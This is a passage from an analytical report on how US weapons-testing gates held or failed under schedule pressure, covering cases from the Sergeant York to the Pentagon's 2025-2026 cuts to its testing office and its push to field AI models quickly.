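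The Navy also had to repair the gate. In 1984 it ordered a review of the whole program to check whether discipline had slipped, and in 1985 it set up the independent Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office. The main burdens are shipyard time and a great deal of paperwork, which the Navy has accepted for decades since the loss of the Thresher.

### Would these gates have held anyway?

| Program | What the sponsor could not have without the evidence | Who refused | Harm before the gate held |
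| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergeant York | Money for more guns | Defense secretary, on DOT&E's findings | No deaths, but 64 guns delivered |
| V-22 Osprey | Full-rate production | Navy and defense secretary, after DOT&E's report and a crash | 23 deaths in 2000 |
| Gerald R. Ford | First deployment | Deputy defense secretary, on DOT&E's objection | None |
| SUBSAFE submarines | Certification to dive to full depth | Engineers and auditors outside the program office | 129 deaths on the Thresher |

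Deaths are the most obvious rival explanation, but they were not always enough to stop a program. The Navy created SUBSAFE because the Thresher sank, and it put off the Osprey decision the day after a crash. Yet the 19 deaths in April 2000 did not stop the Osprey's operational test, and in October the Navy's testers still judged the aircraft suitable for use on land. The December crash killed fewer people, but it came three weeks after DOT&E reported that the aircraft was unreliable, and a mechanical failure helped cause it. The Navy might have treated the crash as bad luck if there had been no report, and the report alone would probably have delayed production by a few weeks. Senator Carl Levin later asked how an aircraft with so many known problems had come within days of approval, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2001).

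Politics and the press explain more of the Sergeant York's cancellation. Large deficits had flattened the defense budget by 1985, and Weinberger had a reputation for never refusing a weapon. A congressional aide told Time that canceling the gun was "vital to saving any fig leaf of Weinberger's viability on the Hill". Denny Smith, a Republican congressman from Oregon, had campaigned against the gun for years. Washington Monthly attributed the cancellation to ridicule, first of the radar amplifiers and then of an Army proposal to add antiaircraft missiles to the antiaircraft gun.

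Ridicule doesn't explain the timing, because Weinberger waited nine months after the magazine's November 1984 article for the test results. He also had a favorable Army evaluation he could have used to keep the program alive. Most likely, politics made him willing to cancel the gun, and DOT&E gave him grounds that the Army could not easily dispute. With only the Army's evaluation, he would have had to overrule his own experts to cancel it.

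A program with few defenders is easier to stop, but the number of defenders seems to matter more for what happens after it is stopped. The Sergeant York's defenders were the Army, Ford Aerospace and about 1,900 workers at one California plant, and the program was canceled. The Osprey had the support of the Marine Corps and provided some 15,000 jobs in 43 states, according to Defense and the National Interest, a website critical of the Pentagon. Congress had refused to let the first Bush administration cancel it between 1989 and 1992. Because the Osprey had that support, the panel could recommend years of repairs without much risk that the program would lose its funding. A gate may be easier to enforce on a popular program, because its managers can survive a delay.

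The Ford is the best evidence that a gate's design matters, since the rival explanations fit it poorly. No one had died, the Navy is a powerful sponsor, and the ship was never in danger of cancellation. Congress may have helped, but DOT&E director Gilmore (2015) testified about the ship to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, after the order. But the same procedure was producing weaker results elsewhere. The Navy is supposed to put every new warship design through a shock trial, but that requirement had been slipping in recent years, according to The War Zone's *Shock Trials or No, the Navy’s Newest Supercarrier*. DOT&E's refusals were effective on the Ford because a deputy secretary chose to support them.

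The four programs that stopped are also a biased sample. In 1985 GAO found that the other major weapons it reviewed, including a cruise missile, an antiradar missile and the B-1B bomber, had too little operational testing before production. A gate is probably more likely to hold when the evaluator is outside the sponsoring service and the sponsor has to wait for something it wants. The Osprey program met both conditions in November 2000, but the Navy was still about to approve the aircraft.

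The armed services, not a president, set all four schedules. The Army set the Sergeant York's, the Marine Corps and Navy set the Osprey's, and the Navy set the Ford's and those of its own submarines. A defense secretary or deputy could therefore overrule the service that set the date, and in SUBSAFE the Navy had deliberately given the decision to people who were not responsible for the schedule. Nobody in the Pentagon could overrule Reagan on the B-1B or George W. Bush on missile defense. Clinton did refuse to deploy a missile defense in 2000, but the Pentagon had set the 2005 target and the program was already late. When a president has promised a date, the officials who judge the evidence work for that president. Congress can still withhold the money, as it did for the Sergeant York until the results were in.

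## Do deadlines cause harm, and does testing cause delay?

The B-1B, the F-35 and the Sergeant York became famous because they went wrong. Auditors write their longest reports about weapons in trouble, so a collection of audit cases will contain many rushed programs whether or not rushing does any harm. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, classed 13 of 31 major weapons (42 percent) as highly concurrent, meaning that production overlapped heavily with development. If overlap made no difference, we would still expect about four in ten failed programs to be highly concurrent.

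GAO's 1990 testimony, *Concurrency in the Acquisition Process*, used examples of this kind to argue against concurrency. A fairer test compares rushed programs with unrushed ones, including programs that went well.

### Overlap, cost and delay

Glass measured overlap by how much operational testing a program left until after the Pentagon had approved initial production:

overlap = (end of test − production approval) ÷ (end of test − start of test) × 100

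Glass measured overlap as the share of testing that remained when the Pentagon approved production. A 12-month test with eight months left at approval has an overlap of 67 percent. For 14 weapons that entered full development in the 1970s and later reached the troops, Glass compared overlap with the growth in unit cost and the delay in reaching initial operational capability. The cost figures exclude the effects of changes in quantity and in inflation forecasts.

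| Overlap | Programs | Average final unit cost, as % of original estimate | Average delay, as % of planned development time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288 | 49 |
| Medium (33–66%) | 5 | 233 | 71 |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 193 | 59 |

Costs rose more in programs with more overlap, but the correlation was only 0.38, so overlap accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. Glass reported a correlation of 0.12 between overlap and delay, so overlap accounted for almost none of the variation in delay. Recalculating the correlation from the study's data gives −0.12, meaning programs with more overlap tended to have slightly shorter delays.

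Fourteen programs are too few to settle much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the cost correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.76, which is compatible with either no effect or a strong one. The sample also excludes the worst outcomes, since every weapon in it reached the troops. Glass named the Sergeant York as a highly concurrent program, but the Pentagon had canceled it, so it is missing from the table.

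Larger samples haven't produced a clearer link. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed 62 programs from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between overlap and meeting cost, schedule or performance goals, though it did not publish detailed data. In *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth*, Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues (1993) used records of 197 weapons at the research organization RAND. They counted the months between the start of low-rate production and the end of operational testing, and found no strong link to cost growth in either direction. Among programs that overlapped the two, more overlap seemed to go with lower cost growth, but they urged caution because some of the recorded dates were wrong.

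The same study found that programs that built prototypes overran their cost estimates by 26 percent, compared with 16 percent for programs that did not. The prototypes probably didn't cause the extra overrun. Drezner and colleagues suggested that the programs with prototypes were technically harder to begin with. Differences in difficulty could also hide the damage from overlap, because a sensible manager rushes the programs that look easy.

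Cost and schedule figures also leave out performance. Drezner and colleagues used the B-1B as their example of a weapon whose cost stayed close to its estimate. It also met its date, so it counts as a success in a table of cost growth and delay. The statistics are weak evidence that overlap is harmless, because they omit the kind of harm testers found in the B-1B.

Some overlapping programs did work. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its main goals without significant delay or cost growth. Glass also listed the Polaris submarine, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter, which others had cited as successes. All of these began in the 1950s, 1960s or early 1970s, and it is hard to know how many less successful programs from those years have been forgotten.

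The biggest gap is that nobody knows how long a concurrent program would have taken without the overlap. Suppose the Army plans to build a truck in five years with overlap and delivers it in six. The truck is 20 percent late, but it still arrives two years earlier than one delivered on time under an eight-year plan without overlap. Glass suggested that Congress could ask the Pentagon for a second plan, with as little overlap as possible, for each of its most important concurrent programs. Analysts could then have compared the two plans.

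### What delayed the programs that were late

Program managers often complain that testing delays weapons, but a 2011 Pentagon review of 40 programs with significant delays found that problems testers had discovered caused delays in 37 of them (*DoD testers not to blame for delays*, 2011). The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, and its chief tester, J. Michael Gilmore, conducted the review. Carter's signature makes the finding somewhat more credible, since a buyer has less reason than a tester to defend testing.

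Gilmore's office updated the analysis three years later with 115 programs, and DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* gives the results. Most programs were late for more than one reason. The last column of the table shows the *p*-value from a regression on the length of the delay. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no link.

| Contribution to the delay | Programs, of 115 | *p*-value for length of delay |
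| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems found in developmental testing | 70 | Above 0.30 |
| Problems found in operational testing | 49 | 0.11 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 0.08 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 0.001 |
| Critical cost breach | 34 | 0.08 |
| Trouble running the tests themselves | 26 | Above 0.30 |

Testers found problems in 87 of the 115 programs, or 76 percent, and in 32 of those, both kinds of test revealed problems. Trouble with the tests themselves affected 23 percent of the programs and was never the only cause of delay.

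DOT&E concluded that fixing defects delays programs but testing does not. The counts support this conclusion, but the regression supports it less well than the office claimed. DOT&E said that defects found in testing significantly affected the length of delays, but neither kind of defect met the office's own threshold for significance (*p* < 0.10). Manufacturing, software and integration problems had by far the strongest link to the length of delays.

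The Army's Spider, a networked landmine system, shows how a defect can stay hidden until late in a program. Developmental tests checked the technical requirements but not whether soldiers could operate the system. According to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), soldiers struggled with the complicated control software in repeated operational tests, and full-rate production came seven years late. Skipping those tests would have kept Spider on schedule but left soldiers with a system they struggled to use.

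Testing alone sometimes delays a program. For the THAAD interceptor, the Missile Defense Agency could not build targets fast enough for the planned flights, and two target failures prevented tests in 2008 and 2009. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) reports that the Navy had trouble running tests in 16 of its 43 late programs, often because ships or targets were not available. More money for targets and ranges would shorten those delays without removing any tests.

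DOT&E also had an interest in the answer. Inside Defense noted that the 2014 analysis could help DOT&E's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over the office's independence. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) gives some outside support, finding that oversight of operational testing had led to few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule.

Two other objections to the study are stronger. DOT&E measured delay against the planned schedule, so a test that was planned for nine months and took nine months counts as no delay, even if four would have been enough. A weapon can also fail a test because it misses a requirement that soldiers don't need. DOT&E would then record a defect, even though the requirement caused the delay. GAO has criticized the Pentagon for overly prescriptive requirements, so this may happen fairly often.

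The office chose 115 cases from the 320 programs on its oversight list, all at least six months late and with a full-rate production decision after 2000. This sample is reasonable for explaining why programs ran late, but it can't show how often testers find serious defects in programs that still finish on time, or how many programs finished on time because testing wasn't thorough enough.

### Delivery dates that stay fixed while milestones slip

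In its July 2026 assessment, GAO reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, which together will cost more than $2.4 trillion. Major programs are now expected to take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years in 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition rules to emphasize speed.

The average changes whenever the Pentagon starts, finishes or restructures a program, so the rise doesn't mean that each program became two years slower. A Department of Defense analysis attributed a drop in median schedule growth between 2015 and 2016 mainly to such changes. Still, the 2020 rules have not yet produced a visible gain in speed.

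GAO also found that several major programs had postponed intermediate milestones during the past year without changing their delivery dates, or had not set new dates. GAO takes this as a sign that the delivery dates are unrealistic and expects the average to rise further. If managers try to keep those dates, they will probably cut testing to make up the lost months. A few more years of records will show whether they delayed delivery or cut the tests.

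The middle tier of acquisition is the closest thing to a general deadline, because programs are supposed to finish within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies. GAO examined eight current programs and found that seven still had immature technologies, and some programs were reaching the end of the pathway without anything troops could use. In these programs, the time limit has not made the technology mature faster. GAO recommended that the Pentagon start such programs only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

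GAO's December 2025 report on testing policy attributed most of the delay to what happens before the tests. GAO said that programs start with optimistic plans and the tests reveal that the plans were wrong. But it also criticized how the Pentagon tests. Air Force test officials said that programs had historically not received findings until the testers signed the final report, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs.

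GAO made 13 recommendations to the secretary of defense and the heads of the military departments. The recommendations were to bring testers into planning early, replace one large test with repeated smaller ones, give testers access to digital twins (virtual copies of a weapon that engineers update as it changes), and collect feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

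GAO did not assess how far the defense secretary's November 2025 memorandum on faster acquisition would address its findings, because the Pentagon had already had GAO's draft report for several months when he issued the memorandum. But GAO's evidence gives little reason to expect the memorandum's cut in test oversight to save much time.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best measurements of how deadlines affect safety reviews come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many drugs each year under similar rules, and researchers can count the safety problems that appear after approval. Weapons programs are too few and too different from one another to be studied this way.

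Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has committed to target review times. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that by 2008 the agency had promised to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law requires the FDA to meet the targets, but it has a strong incentive to because it depends on the fees.

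*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the researchers used approval times for new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could compare decisions before and after the deadlines existed.

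The FDA disputed the finding and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the agency's own records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Such problems include a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a drug label.

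Fifteen percent of 88 is about 13 drugs, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 24 percent. If the FDA and the researchers disagree about how to classify even three or four drugs, the size of the effect changes noticeably.

A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved near the deadline had later safety problems at about 1.9 times the rate of the others. Products reviewed in under 200 days had a lower rate than the rest, which suggests that the problems come from approval close to the deadline rather than from speed itself.

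The main difficulty in both studies is that reviewers may take longer over drugs they have doubts about. Those drugs would then reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later, even if no reviewer felt hurried. The fast reviews may also have involved the easiest drugs. Comparing reviews with those at the same stage in the decades before 1992 helps with this, but the drugs changed over that time. The evidence is stronger than the weapons statistics and supports a moderate suspicion that deadlines cause some harm, but it does not prove it.

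The FDA's deadlines also put less pressure on reviewers than a promised delivery date would, because the agency can meet them by refusing a drug or asking for more data when it has doubts. An Army manager who has promised trucks by month 24 can meet that deadline only by delivering them. If deadlines cause some harm even at the FDA, they could easily cause more in a weapons program.

Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and colleagues' argument that hiring more reviewers would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk. They did not conclude that the FDA should go back to slow reviews. Faster reviews also help patients who need the drugs, and a study that counts only safety problems leaves out that benefit.

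### The argument for speed

Audits of weapons also leave out the harm caused by delay. DOT&E reports on the faults of weapons that arrive, but no office reports on soldiers hurt because a weapon had not arrived yet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the November 2025 memorandum, said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The Pentagon would accept more failed projects and wasted money so that troops would spend less time using outdated equipment against an enemy.

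A 12-year program may deliver a weapon designed for an enemy that has since changed its tactics. Delay also costs money. Drezner and colleagues found that longer programs tended to have more cost growth, though partly because long programs accumulate improvements as well as problems.

The Iraq war is the strongest example. Roadside bombs were the main cause of US troop deaths, and in February 2005 Marines in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs). MRAPs have a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below, and armies in southern Africa had used similar designs for decades. The Pentagon did not make them its top buying priority until May 2007. It then moved quickly, and more than 13,000 were in the field by the summer of 2009.

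The Pentagon fielded the MRAPs quickly without skipping testing. It bought sample vehicles from several manufacturers, tested how well they withstood blasts, and dropped some of the makers. Other tests, including trials with ordinary users, continued while factories were producing in quantity. GAO later attributed the speed largely to proven technology, a short list of requirements and plenty of money. Some vehicles still rolled over, and many were too heavy for the roads in Afghanistan, so the Pentagon refitted some and bought a lighter model. Analysts still dispute how many lives the MRAPs saved compared with cheaper armored vehicles.

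A simple calculation shows when fielding an untested weapon makes sense. Suppose drones kill ten soldiers a month in the area that the Army's new truck would defend, and a truck that works would save five of them. If the truck doesn't work, soldiers may trust it and take risks they would otherwise avoid, so *h* more of them die each month. Let *p* be the chance that the truck works. Sending it early saves lives on average if:

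5*p* > *h*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *h* / (5 + *h*)

If a faulty truck does no harm, so that *h* is zero, the Army should send it even when success is unlikely. If *h* is 5, the chance of success must be above 50%, and if *h* is 15, it must be above 75%. The calculation leaves out money, which favors testing, and the chance that commanders would notice a bad truck and withdraw it, which favors speed.

The Pentagon had good reason to believe the MRAP would work, because its basic design had a long record and the blast tests came first. If the vehicle performed worse than expected, a soldier in it would usually be no worse off than in a Humvee, apart from the risk of rolling over.

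The Patriot missile defense system shows that *h* can be more than zero. An operational test in 2002 found that the newest version did not meet all of its main requirements. The Army delayed full-rate production but kept buying missiles. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units performed well against simple missiles, as expected from the test, but they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three allied airmen.

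Hegseth's phrase works best when the extra acquisition risk is financial. The Pentagon can pay three companies to build competing prototypes, or open a production line before it knows whether it will need one, and soldiers lose nothing if the money is wasted. The phrase works less well for testing, because if the Pentagon skips a test and the weapon is faulty, soldiers discover the fault in combat and the acquisition risk becomes operational risk.

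The Army has sometimes sent a weapon to troops early and kept the later gate. Its guided artillery fuze, which steers a shell by GPS, worked 63 percent of the time in tests in 2009 and 2010, short of the planned 87 percent. The Army changed the design, tested the fuze again and in 2013 sent about 1,300 to deployed troops under an urgent release. It did not approve full-rate production until 2016, after a successful operational test. In the meantime, it had checked fuzes from a new factory and found reliability problems.

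The Army also used an urgent release to send troops 66 Spider landmine systems in 2009, the year an operational test found the system neither effective nor suitable. The troops reported only limited use.

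## What has happened to testing as the Pentagon speeds AI into use?

The Army could send its fuzes to troops early and still face a later test because an office outside the Army, DOT&E, was there to judge the results. Since May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut DOT&E to about a third of its authorized civilian posts and ordered the creation of a board that can waive test requirements for AI. He told DOT&E to drop work not required by law, and the board can waive only requirements not set by law. Neither order changes the operational-testing law for weapons, but most of the Pentagon's rules for testing AI are policy rather than law.

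### A smaller testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days and eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office issued six layoff notices between June and October, before a stopgap budget law paused layoffs across the government. It was back up to 45 posts by September and had the same number in January 2026. GAO gives the numbers by unit.

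| DOT&E unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89, so the other 37 posts were probably in parts of the office that closed. The reorganization eliminated two directorates, one for space and missile defense and one for policy and emerging technologies. The second would have handled many questions about AI. The cyber and space units recovered fastest. The land unit, which would oversee systems like the Army's drone truck, went from 19 posts to five.

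The office lost fewer people than posts, because some posts were empty. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 106 filled civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff when the order came out. Even by the lower count, a limit of 30 posts meant losing more than 60 percent of the civilians.

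Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Salaries can explain only a small part of that, about $24 million if each of the 96 lost posts cost $250,000 a year. Most of the savings must therefore come from contracts, including those for the analysts who help DOT&E process test results. One support contract was with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that also manages the office's test data. GAO found that stopping work on that contract disrupted DOT&E's access to the data for about two months.

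The argument that DOT&E is redundant has some merit, since the services run their own tests and GAO acknowledged that the reorganization streamlined some processes. But the services also want their weapons approved, which is why Congress created DOT&E.

The list of programs that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E had decided it no longer needed to watch some of the rest. The office had about two programs per authorized post before the order and almost four after the partial recovery. If the list had stayed at 265, the office would have had almost six programs for each of its 45 posts. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO they had taken on more programs, often in fields they did not know well. They mentioned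 electronic warfare in particular, the field in which testers found a basic flaw in the B-1B.

The middle tier of acquisition has the least oversight. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these faster programs, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. For the other 95 or so, the services' own testers may be the only people who know the test results. The operational-testing law does not explicitly cover the middle tier, so DOT&E's work there is the kind of non-statutory function that Hegseth told it to cut. Many new AI projects could use the middle tier or the separate software pathway.

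GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect DOT&E would otherwise have caught. Its finding was about risk, and much of the evidence came from action officers, who had lost colleagues and had an interest in more staff. But they warned of "undocumented" shortfalls, which would be hard for an auditor to find within a year, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance.

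The office may also have lost influence. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. After the reorganization, DOT&E gave their duties to lower-ranking staff who also kept their existing jobs. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) quoted GAO's finding that the senior posts had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the leaders of weapon programs. A junior official would find it harder to hold out as DOT&E did on the Gerald R. Ford, when it refused the Navy's plans for three years before a deputy secretary backed the office.

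Congress asked DOT&E to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not done so by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should explicitly require some oversight of middle-tier programs. Such a requirement would protect that oversight from another order aimed at non-statutory functions.

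### Thirty days from release to use

In the AI strategy memo he signed on January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the newest models can be in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He also made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

Read literally, the sentence requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a new model within a month, but not to deploy one that has failed a test. But the memo gives officials many more reasons to deploy than to wait. The CDAO must measure deployment speed and cycle time for the main projects, report on them monthly, and rank AI efforts by "speed and impact". Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission, and said that these would largely determine future funding. The required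 measures do not include a system's failure rate.

The memo requires some evaluation. Within 90 days, the CDAO was to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" so that officials could avoid models with ideological tuning. It was also to set criteria for robust experimentation. Hegseth wanted operators to try AI in the field, give feedback within days and get updates quickly. Frequent trials with real users are good practice, and GAO has recommended them for weapons. But an experiment works as a gate only if a bad result can stop the system, and the memo has no rule providing for that.

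Hegseth's reason for the hurry is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". As with the drone truck, this general argument for speed depends on how much harm a faulty system does. The memo applies the same 30-day target to an AI system that drafts documents, where a mistake wastes some time, and to one that recommends buildings for air strikes, where a mistake can kill people.

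The month has to cover contracts, security checks and integration as well as testing, and models may arrive faster than testers can handle them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would receive 32 a year, or one every 11 days. If each took a month of work, two or three models would be in testing at any time, not counting retests of older versions that operators still use.

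The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO had also lost senior leaders and technical staff, and that budget documents for fiscal 2026 showed its chief technology officer's unit no longer existed.

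### The Barrier Removal Board

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. The wording is ambiguous, though. He clearly wants more data sharing and hiring, so he could also mean obstacles that slow testing down, such as a shortage of ranges.

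Hegseth's speech that month at SpaceX's Texas headquarters did not settle the question. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, C. Todd Lopez reports that Hegseth called barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

Under the memo, the undersecretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements and pass other problems up for immediate resolution. The board can waive a service's own rule that a new model must pass a field trial, or a Pentagon manual on how to test AI, but not the operational test that the law requires before full-rate production. The memo does not require the board to give written reasons for a waiver, set an end date for it, consult testers, ask for other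 evidence instead, or tell Congress.

The Pentagon has published no list of what the board has waived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the waivers dropped important tests or mostly duplicate paperwork. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's lack of testing capacity, still think that clearing away non-statutory barriers was necessary and overdue. Security approval is a plausible example of such a barrier, since a program may have to produce the same evidence again when a second part of the department wants to use its software. The memo also asks for "reciprocity", which means that one office accepts another's approval. This saves time and loses little evidence.

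The undersecretary who runs the board also has an interest in speed. The CDAO once reported directly to the deputy secretary, but the Pentagon moved it under this undersecretary in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The undersecretary now oversees the office that deploys the models, receives the monthly progress reports, and can waive rules that might slow deployment. In the submarine program SUBSAFE, by contrast, a manager who controls the schedule cannot grant an exception.

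The Army can sometimes speed up a slow test instead of waiving it. In October 2026 it launched Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to shorten the security approval process for companies that want to sell it software. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army plans to add frontier AI models to speed up the security testing. If this works, the testing requirement will stay in place and take less time to meet. But the Army would need to check how often the AI misses a flaw, and a security test can't show whether the software does its job.

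### The July demonstrations and GenAI.mil

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects" in the memo. Three are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting, Agent Network develops AI agents for battle planning and for the steps that lead to a strike, and Ender's Foundry builds AI-driven simulations. Open Arsenal and Project Grant are for intelligence, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Enterprise Agents is for office work, and GenAI.mil gives the whole department access to commercial AI models.

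Each project had to show progress to senior officials every month, and its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by July 9, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not said where the projects stood.

A project that delays its demonstration because the system doesn't work yet has done the right thing. But the memo set the date without requiring evidence, so Congress would learn little from whether a demonstration took place. The deputy secretary may learn more from the monthly reports. The delay did not stop all seven projects, since GenAI.mil was in wide use well before July.

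GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The next month, Hegseth announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join it. The site passed 1.6 million users in six months, more than half of the memo's goal of serving three million people.

When the Pentagon launched the site, it cited a security certification that allows staff to enter sensitive but unclassified information. It did not cite any test of how accurately the tools performed military staff work. Certification covers the security of the network and its data, which is important because a leak of personnel records or plans could do serious harm. But it would not detect a model that misquotes regulations or invents a spare part.

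For many uses this may be a reasonable risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Pentagon officials are using AI to write the reports Congress requires, which increased from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, said AI had greatly cut the time this takes. Someone who knows the subject can check a draft report, and the harm from an error is usually small. But Congress also learns about weapon tests through reports, so mistakes in them could weaken its oversight.

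The stakes are higher in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. The military could easily staff that, but people tend to trust confident recommendations, especially ones with exact coordinates, and a tired reviewer may approve most of them. Only a test with real operators could show how many bad targets they catch.

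Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. It came out in April 2025, so it covers models much older than those in use now. Hegseth could cite these figures as a reason to stop using old models. But they don't show that a newer model is safe for targeting, and a general test of factual knowledge is weak evidence of the quality of a target list. Kane and Chaudhry's better argument is that error rates vary greatly between tasks, so the Pentagon has to test each important use separately.

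They add that rushed testing can defeat the purpose of rapid deployment. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators may stop using it after seeing a few odd mistakes. An office that measures success by usage would eventually notice the drop, but it might not learn whether people stopped because the model was bad or they had lost trust in a good one.

### Replicator's missed date

In an earlier program, the Pentagon set a delivery date for autonomous systems without changing how it tests them. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator. She promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest, to help offset China's advantage in numbers.

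By then the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones, according to press reports. The reports blamed unreliable or expensive systems, slow manufacturing and the lack of software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. More lenient testing would not have solved these problems, though it might have let the Pentagon count more drones as delivered, some of which would not have worked.

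Hicks, who had made the promise, left office in January 2025, which probably made the date easier to miss. Replicator is therefore poor evidence about how a gate would fare under a president who had promised a date and was still in office. In mid-2026 Hegseth put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems, reporting directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). One manager may solve the coordination problem, but the change also gives more control to an official whose main job is delivery.

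### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Pentagon's strictest policy gate for AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it.

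For the weapons that raise the most concern, a panel of senior officials must approve the project before full development and again before fielding. Its members come from the policy, technology and acquisition sides of the Pentagon and from the Joint Staff. Some systems are exempt, probably including the Army's drone truck if it only defended itself or a base against incoming drones and an operator could step in. The truck would still have to meet the testing standards.

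The directive also requires further testing after any change made to the system following its first operational test, to check that its safety features still work. If the Army replaced the truck's drone-recognition model, it would have to repeat at least some of the tests. Lavin and colleagues similarly require a system to return to an earlier readiness level when a component changes.

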